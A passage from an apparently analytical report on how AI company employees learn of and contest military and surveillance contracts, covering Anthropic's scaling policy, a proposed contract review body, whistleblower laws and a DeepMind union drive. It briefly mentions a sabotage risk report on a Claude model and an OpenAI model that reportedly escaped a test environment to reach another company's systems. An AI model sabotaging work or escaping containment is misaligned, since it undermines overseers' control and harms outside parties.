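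A smaller change in July may matter more for military contracts. In April, Anthropic listed national security restrictions and contractual obligations to third parties as reasons for removing text from the public report. The July version applies the same list to the copy for regular-clearance staff. A customer's secrecy clause could therefore justify removing a passage from the copy most employees read. Anthropic now promises to disclose each redaction in the public version, but makes no such promise about the staff version.

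Anthropic shares one forward-looking document with all full-time employees, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Because the goals concern safety work, staff would not learn about a planned contract from it.

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap and the Risk Reports in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It also dropped its earlier commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomed the new documents for making the company more transparent, though they "still largely rely on self-reporting". GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.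 Anthropic's staff gained more to read but lost a firm promise they could have held their leaders to.

### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic promises to maintain a process for "anonymous or identified reports regarding potential noncompliance with this policy". Staff can choose who receives a report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the options must also include a director. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Senator Warren's office had asked OpenAI how many reports to its Integrity Line reached the directors. Anthropic has to update its board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

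In early 2026, the company added more reporting channels to this process and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). Engineers outside a deal usually have only some of the facts, so this lets them ask a question without accusing anybody.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that Anthropic's reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other internal policies, unpublished when AIWI wrote, dealt with lawbreaking and other misconduct. An employee who thinks a surveillance contract is wrong could use the reporting policy only by arguing that the contract creates a catastrophic risk or breaks a procedure in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft's Trusted Technology Review is broader, letting employees report a breach of any company policy on developing or deploying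 technology.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage current or former employees from "publicly raising safety concerns". OpenAI and Google both had such agreements when employees left over the events described earlier. This promise protects someone who warns that a model is dangerous. If someone leaves because of who the customer is, it may be legally unclear whether their objection counts as a safety concern.

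### Have staff used these clauses?

There is public evidence that Anthropic shares risk information internally. In February 2026 it published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic removed some text from the public version but shared it with an internal team that tests its safety arguments, and with its technical employees more broadly. The same team had reviewed a trial report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) published the team's review alongside one from METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic finished that trial report in October 2025, five months after releasing the model.

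Leaders have also depended on what staff know. Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of autonomous work to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February 2026 finding about automated research. Those 16 had some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, since the finding rested on their judgement. They had this authority over a question about the model's abilities, which researchers can answer better than executives can.

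Evidence that anyone has used the reporting process is harder to find. Anthropic mentions no employee reports in the updates it posted about the policy up to May 2026. It does list breaches found in its own review in 2024, such as completing a set of tests three days late. Staff may have reported nothing serious, or Anthropic may have dealt with their reports privately, as its rules allow.

Sharing a document widely does not correct what its writers have missed, as an error in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows. Anthropic later disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had been off on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Only a reader who knew how the platforms worked could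 have noticed the omission. Of 1,197 conversations flagged as high risk, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attack tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

### Customers and contracts

One clause in the policy deals with customers. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". The policy does not require the review to happen before a contract is signed, or require anyone to tell staff about it. The policy also covers catastrophic risk, so a contract to analyse the phone records of a million people could pass the review. Anthropic leaves harms of that sort to its separate usage policy, which it had already loosened for the Pentagon's suppliers.

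The policy's Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic has "publicly deployed" and certain models it uses internally. Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplies to national security customers, does not clearly belong to either group.

Anthropic's two best-known promises about how its models may be used concern mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. It made both in contract talks with the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise such terms, and that the company's plan to sell shares to the public, filed in June 2026, will make costly limits harder to defend. Anthropic can also weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it did in February. But the board must approve any change, and the company must publish the new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it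 takes effect. If Anthropic moved the two limits into the policy, staff would at least find out when it removed one.

### Turner's review body

Alex Turner, who left Google over the Gemini agreement, designed a set of rules based on who the customer is and how the AI will be used. Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) is a general version of the 25-page proposal he sent to Demis Hassabis that April. It applies to AI supplied to armies, police forces, intelligence services and immigration agencies, but not to ordinary cloud storage and computing.

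The proposed alternative has two standards. The first requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force, meaning that an identifiable person forms an independent judgement about the target. A system fails this standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to assess, even if a person presses the button. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles are exempt. The second standard bars using AI to build a profile of a person from bulk data, including data bought from companies, unless investigators already have specific grounds to look into that person. A judge must also approve any profiling of people in the United States, or of US citizens and permanent residents abroad.

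A review body of seven senior employees, appointed by the company's chief scientist, would check contracts against these standards. At least four would come from AI research or development, two from teams that sell to or work with government, and one from another field such as the law of war. The two from government teams would have to withdraw from reviewing any deal that their own team or managers negotiated. Reviewers would spend a fifth of their working time on reviews, with support from at least four full-time staff.

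Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling go to the review body before signature. Everything else can go ahead, with a check within 15 business days. Turner says the delay is capped at ten days, but his text gives the reviewers ten business days, plus ten more if they issue a written hold. The review period starts only when they confirm that they have all the documents, so a review can take up to four working weeks from that point.

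The body cannot block a contract. It reports a finding of non-compliance to the chief scientist, who has two business days to accept the contract anyway or refer it to the chief executive. The contract is on hold until one of them begins to correct the problem or explains in writing why the company will proceed. Another clause gives leaders 30 days to write such an explanation, presumably for contracts already running, but a company adopting the text would need to make that clear. Once a year the body tells all AI staff how many contracts it reviewed, how many failed and how often leaders went ahead regardless.

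| Question | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Turner's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief scientist or chief executive |
| Whom must they hear first? | Internal critics of the draft Risk Report | Seven reviewers, if the contract might involve targeting or profiling |
| What do ordinary staff see? | A lightly redacted Risk Report every three to six months | Yearly totals, including overrides; compliance status on request for those assigned to a project |
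| How do they report a breach? | To the officer or another recipient, anonymously if they wish | To the body's own staff, anonymously if they wish; assessment within ten business days |
| Are customer contracts covered? | Major ones, for consistency with a policy on catastrophic risk | Yes, for AI supplied to agencies with coercive powers |
| When do staff hear of a rule change? | By the day it takes effect | 30 days before changes to the review body |

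Turner argues that a record of careful review would help an AI supplier defend itself in court, which would give leaders a selfish reason to accept the proposal. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor sued over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, although the company had been working for the government. Turner acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a similar theory. A company lawyer would attend the body's meetings so that its papers stayed confidential under attorney-client privilege. That protection is less certain than he suggests, because American courts protect requests for legal advice, not every meeting a lawyer attends.

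The voting rules have a flaw. The body can send a disputed finding to the company's board of directors if six of its seven members agree, or five if the finding concerns the use of force. If both members from the government business have withdrawn, the remaining five would have to be unanimous to send the board a finding about a weapons contract, and could never send it one about surveillance. Turner included the route to the board as something he could concede in negotiation, so he may not have worried much about it. A company that wanted to keep the route could base the voting thresholds on only the members entitled to vote.

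### A contract negotiated over months

Google's talks with the Pentagon lasted at least ten weeks, from the first press report on 13 February to the signature on 27 April. If the sales side had given the review body a complete file by Monday 30 March, the reviewers could have taken all twenty business days and still finished by 27 April. At least four people from the AI side would have read the full terms while Google could still change them. Reading the terms matters because military AI deals may lack standard federal contract clauses. According to Lawfare, many are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, in which the safeguards are whatever the two sides negotiate.

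The Gemini contract would probably have failed Turner's proposed rules, which would allow AI on networks cut off from the supplier only for tasks such as translation and logistics, and only with the model's ability to do targeting or profiling removed. Google agreed to supply its main model for any lawful purpose and to adjust its filters on request. Under Turner's rules, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, would have had two business days to approve the contract personally or refer it to Sundar Pichai, who would have had to change it or defend it in writing.

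Most of Google's AI staff would still have learned nothing before the contract was signed. The reviewers' discussions are confidential, and the yearly report gives totals by type of agency without naming contracts. If Google signed an 18-month contract just after one report, staff would see the override in the next report, when the contract had six months left. Maven's opponents had 13 months. Six months could be enough time to oppose a renewal, if staff could work out which contract had been counted in the total.

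An engineer assigned to a project could find out sooner by asking for its compliance status, which Turner would require the body to provide within ten business days. The body may reply that a review is under way and give an expected completion date. Companies sometimes bring in engineers for demonstrations or planning before they sign a contract, so an engineer could learn from this reply that a contract was coming and roughly when. After an override, the body would identify the standard that the contract failed and say whether the chief scientist or the chief executive approved the override. The engineer could then refuse to work on the project. The replies are unclassified internal messages, so the engineer could presumably discuss them with colleagues, although Turner does not say so.

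Contracts also change during negotiation. A customer may demand a new clause after the file is complete, and Turner sets no rule for whether a late change restarts the clock. Google described the Gemini agreement as an extension of an existing contract, so a company adopting Turner's design would need to state that it also covers amendments to existing contracts.

### A deal done in a day

The design works poorly for a deal like OpenAI's in February 2026, when staff heard about the talks on Thursday evening and Sam Altman announced an agreement on Friday night. Turner includes no emergency procedure, so the company would have to wait for the reviewers, break its own rule, or ask the reviewers for an answer the same day.

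Leaders in a hurry might prefer a quick finding of non-compliance. The rules would allow the body to reject the contract on Friday afternoon, the chief executive to write a page of explanation, and the company to sign that evening. Seven people would have read the terms first, which may be more scrutiny than OpenAI's contract received. But they would have had only a few hours to study a text that outside lawyers were still arguing about the following week.

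Turner's proposal could leave ordinary staff less informed than OpenAI's were. Altman sent them a memo and held a meeting, and the public criticism that followed helped bring about new terms within days. The proposal requires neither a memo nor a meeting. If a company relied on the yearly report instead, its employees might learn of the override many months after it was too late to amend the contract. A short notice to staff when a review begins, naming the type of customer and the expected end date, would fix much of this problem. It would also make leaks more likely, which is presumably why a proposal meant to win over executives omits it.

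The customer might refuse to wait anyway. According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats several kinds of oversight as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Turner also proposes that the company ask to see the government's legal reasoning whenever a contract permits "all lawful use". He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms in April, and thinks Google should then have walked away. So the review could have helped Google decide to refuse the contract, but it would not have produced one that both sides accepted.

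### What classification would block

Two or three of the seven reviewers would have security clearances. They would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, such as whether the system keeps a person in control of each strike. If the others doubted the summary, they could ask a second cleared person to check it. The yearly report would give the number of reviews that classification had restricted. This would address part of Microsoft's difficulty in Israel, where headquarters may not have known that its cleared employees had information they could not share with it.

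Turner also says that nobody may use classification to hide a contract's existence, customer or general purpose from the review body. A company can impose that rule on its managers but not on the government. If a programme's existence is secret, the cleared reviewers cannot reveal it to the other four or five, whatever the company's policy. Turner says the company should decline such work.

Turner also argues that the reviewers' conclusions belong to the company and that the government has no authority to classify them. That is probably right for a finding that says only "compliant", but more doubtful for a finding that a weapon fails the standard on human control, because an adversary could use it to learn how the weapon works. Turner allows for this by offering the reviewer an outside lawyer and suspending the duty to report if that lawyer confirms a real legal risk. In those cases, the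 uncleared reviewers would know that a problem might exist, and ordinary staff would see one more restricted review in the yearly total.

The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that legislators set up independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. These reviewers could inspect how the military uses a model after delivery, which a supplier's employees often cannot do. They would be independent of the company's chief scientist, but would have no particular reason to keep its engineers informed.

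### Would a board hold up under pressure?

Hassabis is sceptical of governance boards. He once tried to separate DeepMind from Google under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis has since said that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he prefers mutual trust and a seat at the table where leaders make decisions.

Turner replies that someone with a say in the company's decisions faces the same pressure with worse incentives. An executive owns shares, is friends with other executives, and may find it painful to admit that the company has gone wrong. Outsiders also can't see what the executive argued for. Turner points to the Gemini agreement, which has no binding limits on use even though Hassabis ran the laboratory that built the model. He may have prevented something worse, but nobody outside those discussions can check.

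The record of boards partly supports Hassabis. Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board failed to stop releases it had not approved, and Google's reviewers could not keep AI tools from Israel's military. OpenAI's directors did act in a crisis, but most of those who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within days. However, Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, so reviewers may sometimes succeed when the company has little to lose.

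Turner's design relies less than most on reviewers' courage, because they only have to record a disagreement and let others count it. It depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints all seven reviewers. Turner had hoped Dean would lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea and left Google in August. Under the proposed rules, the body's chair would then have taken over the chief scientist's powers, including choosing new members, and staff would have heard within a week. A company could still dissolve the body, but it would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Google had no such obligation when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

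It is harder to predict whether leaders would mind the yearly count. A report of three overrides might cause an uproar at a company whose researchers can easily find other jobs, but go almost unnoticed at one where people fear layoffs. No major cloud company had adopted anything comparable when Turner published the proposal, so there is no past experience to judge from.

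## Laws that protect or require disclosure

Anthropic and Google have both weakened their own written promises, but they can't change the law. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report serious dangers, and European Union law has protected a wider group since August. New York's AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such protection, and a federal bill that would cover most AI workers is still before Congress. These protections cover employees who report something they already know, but none of these measures requires a company to tell its staff about a contract before signing it.

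### The agreement OpenAI gave departing staff

Legislators took up whistleblower protection for AI company staff after a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later revealed Microsoft's India test, was leaving OpenAI, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity if he refused. He refused even though the law offered him little protection, and OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

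That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, to let staff report anonymously to directors and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

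### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the law's whistleblower protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

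California's SB 53 gives special protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. This probably covers safety testers but not the sales staff and lawyers who know most about a pending contract. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

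Under SB 53, covered employees may report violations of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

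The danger clause sets a high threshold. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have used the clause only if they had reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least quarterly, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023. But monthly updates can come too late to affect a contract. Google signed the Gemini agreement 26 days after Alex Turner sent his proposal to Demis Hassabis, so a company could have met a monthly deadline and still replied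 after signing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or publishes false statements about its safety work. Employees who suffer retaliation have to sue. They need to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

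SB 53's burden of proof matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were not a reason for the dismissal. She denies the accusation. The burden of proof would suit a dispute like this one, but a warning about child safety would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

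In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless welcomed SB 53's secure reporting channel and its duty to remind employees of their rights. Employees outside safety work can still use California's general whistleblower law to report legal violations, including those of SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators copied much of California's approach, but not its protection for employees. As introduced, the RAISE Act had whistleblower protections, but legislators later removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Staff in New York therefore depend on the state's general labour law. Sayidali and colleagues single it out as broader than most state laws, which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

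The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter with companies than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, which gives employees and the public no right to sue.

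Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general was setting up an enforcement unit. The registration form covers owners, addresses and contacts, so employees who read it would learn nothing about customers.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity.

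The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but AIWI points out that its protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Most of DeepMind's London staff are probably not covered, because Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblowing law.

People can also report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions through an inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Google's talks with the Pentagon lasted about ten weeks, so a similar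 contract could be signed before the feedback arrived.

The Commission started enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on the day the protection began. It can demand documents, inspect models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Those fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, while each member state sets its own penalties for retaliation.

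### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It went to a Senate committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, the US attorney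 general or a member of Congress.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about a company's failure to respond appropriately. With those words, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as setting up a working group.

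Under the bill, an employee who won a case could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. The bill sets no fines, and it doesn't require companies to run an internal channel or reply to reports. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. They also note that courts have not settled whether a successful employee recovers unvested equity. For a senior researcher, that equity could be worth much more than the salary.

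The bill would only partly have solved Kokotajlo's problem. OpenAI could not have enforced a confidentiality agreement against him over a protected report to Congress, but it could still have asked him to sign one, and a departing employee who didn't know the law might have signed and kept quiet. He also took his concerns to a newspaper, and the bill would not protect that disclosure.

Congress might also override the state laws. A House draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The House draft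 includes a section against retaliation. It is unclear whether a state rule on whistleblowers counts as "targeting the development" of models. If it does, California's safety staff could lose their right to monthly updates, unless Congress included the same right in the federal law.

### A contract that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company suspects that the company is about to sign a contract letting the military use its model for any lawful purpose. The researcher has heard a rumour and noticed some odd meetings in a manager's calendar, and thinks the contract would be wrong but not illegal.

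| Law | Must the company tell the researcher before signing? | Would an internal objection be protected? | Would telling the press be protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only for safety staff who reasonably suspect a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU directive, for staff with EU contracts | No | Only for a suspected breach of EU law | Only for a suspected breach, and usually as a last resort |
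| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | No | Only if the researcher reasonably believes the company is breaking federal law or mishandling a serious danger | No |

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a safety researcher could not rely on the danger clause by arguing that the military might lawfully use the model to kill many people. New York's definition has the same exclusion. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a purely military contract would seldom involve a breach of the Act that an employee could report.

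SB 53 could still help if a company promised in its published framework to review major contracts before signing them, and then skipped the review. The company would be breaking the law as well as its own policy, and a covered employee could report that to the attorney general. However, this legal risk also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

The federal bill would protect more of the researcher's possible disclosures. If the researcher told a supervisor that the model is too unreliable to choose targets and that leaders have ignored the evidence, that might count as reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if the contract is legal. An objection that the company should not work for armies would not count.

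Protection also depends on what the researcher knows. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", and the federal bill has a similar test. A researcher who has only heard a rumour and seen a calendar entry has poor grounds for believing that a contract lacks safeguards, and may have no way to see the draft. Leaders who tell staff less therefore make it harder for them to qualify for protection when they object.

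In California and New York, the closest thing staff have to a right to be told is the rule on transparency reports. A developer must publish the intended uses of a new or substantially modified frontier model, and any general restrictions on those uses, by the time it releases the model. The company can therefore wait to publish the report until launch, when it has already committed itself. It doesn't need a new report to supply an existing model to a new customer. Labour law on consultation can give staff early notice, but this depends on the country and on how staff organise.

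Other federal laws already protect employees of government contractors, including defence contractors, who report wrongdoing. They would help an employee who knew that the company had lied to the Pentagon in its bid, but would do little for someone who objected to a lawful, honestly negotiated deal.

### When the information is classified

The researcher has fewer options if the military has classified the intended use. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which generally excludes giving classified information to a journalist or an uncleared manager. The researcher can safely give it even to a member of Congress only through an authorised procedure. The EU directive also leaves the laws on classified information in force.

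SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in a signed military contract might therefore override an employee's right to report. This exception should matter less while the contract is still a draft, though a confidentiality agreement covering the talks could raise the same problem. Employees may thus be in a better legal position before the company signs, when they are least likely to know about the contract.

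A researcher without a clearance might work out from a calendar that a deal is coming. That person may hold no classified information, and can ask a manager about the contract without revealing any, but none of these laws requires the manager to answer.

### What companies publish about their channels

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic describes its process for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and Microsoft has a channel called Trusted Technology Review. These channels can accept concerns about less than catastrophic risks, so they may be more useful to ordinary engineers than SB 53. But a company can change them, and an employee has less legal recourse if the company ignores them.

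Almost no public information exists about how often staff use these channels or what happens to their reports. California should provide the first official figures, because from January 2027 its attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary need not count reports that stay inside a company. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since employees who fear retaliation may report nothing.

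### The case for narrow coverage

Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, while Anthropic supported it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower section and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

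The risk of leaks is a reasonable argument for limiting who can disclose information and to whom. A frontier developer's training methods may be worth billions, and each person who can lawfully take information outside the company adds to that risk. Companies also know less about contractors than about their own staff, and a hostile government could try to recruit those contractors. These are good reasons not to give everyone a right to talk to the press, but weaker reasons to stop people from talking to the authorities. California keeps employees' reports out of public records, and officials must consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. An employee can also usually describe a danger without handing over the model.

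Excluding contractors also has a drawback, because they may notice problems that employees miss, such as the switched-off filters on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. Gitau and colleagues are also concerned about researchers at outside organisations that test models before release. If such a researcher discovered that a developer had published only its favourable results, the federal bill might not protect the researcher from retaliation by the developer, who is not their employer.

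Companies may also fear frivolous claims. An employee who expects to lose their job could file a report first and then call the dismissal retaliation, and the company would have to meet a demanding standard of proof. Sayidali and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific" danger has been a test in federal whistleblower law for decades, so courts have experience applying it. The reasonable-belief test should also exclude many weak claims.

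Narrow definitions can also exclude strong claims. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Some of those complaints may have had no merit, but the department dismissed them without deciding whether they did. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. The EU directive targets bad faith more directly by requiring member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

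## The DeepMind union campaign and the legal right to be consulted

Labour law, unlike the whistleblower laws, can make an employer talk to its staff about some subjects before it acts. Employees of Google DeepMind in London are trying to form a union, mainly because of Google's military contracts. But even if they succeed, British law will require Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holidays.

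### From a letter to a union

In May 2024 nearly 200 employees, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed an internal letter asking the company to drop its military customers. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that August that the signatories wanted leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military access to DeepMind's technology, and create a governance body to prevent such use in future. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of service.

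Google had noted internally that Israel's requirements would override those terms under Project Nimbus, but the note became public only later, so the signatories could not ask Ibrahim about it. She may not have seen it either.

The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). In May 2026, days after Google signed the Gemini agreement, the CWU announced that its members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Recognition would make the CWU and a second union, Unite, the staff's official representatives in bargaining. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers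 vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the wider staff had not voted, so the result doesn't show how many colleagues agreed.

The campaigners want Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also want it to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. None of these demands would by itself require Google to tell staff about a contract before signing it, although the ethics body's rules could. One researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or on Alphabet's board.

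Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). It offered to meet the unions through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

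On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides recognition disputes, on behalf of about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. The organisers emailed all UK staff that day to say they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hope British employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the group at 1,200 and expected a vote soon, but gave no date.

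### How recognition works

A union can win recognition even if the employer refuses it. The steps below come from *Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guidance for applications made since 30 October 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The union asks the employer for recognition | 10 working days to reply | Google declined in May but offered talks |
| The two sides negotiate | 20 working days, or longer if both agree | Several meetings, no agreement |
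| The union applies, and the committee checks that at least 10% of the group are members | 10 working days, which the committee can extend | Unions applied on 12 November |
| The two sides agree which staff the union would represent, or the committee decides | 20 working days to agree, then 10 to decide | Unions propose about 1,000 people |
| The staff vote, unless the committee recognises the union because most of them are already members | The committee sets the date | Organisers expect a vote within months |
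| The two sides agree how to bargain, or the committee imposes a procedure | Follows recognition | Not reached |

Unions now need only a majority of the votes cast to win a recognition ballot. Until April 2026, their supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the whole group the union wanted to represent, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). If 500 of DeepMind's 1,000 staff voted, 251 votes would be enough, whereas the old rule would have required 400.

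Once the committee accepts an application, the unions can pay an independent person to send their material to everyone in the group, using home addresses that the employer must supply. Organisers could then reach colleagues without relying on Google's internal forums. But acceptance also carries a risk, because the unions then can't apply again for the same group for three years.

Recognition takes much longer than a contract negotiation. Google's talks with the Pentagon took about ten weeks. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the group and each stage takes its standard time, the Central Arbitration Committee will not settle that question until about the middle of January 2027, eight months after the unions first asked for recognition. The ballot would come after that. The committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that the CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in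 Cambridge in May 2025 and was refused in June 2026. A union would therefore have to be recognised before talks with a customer began.

### Pay, hours and holidays

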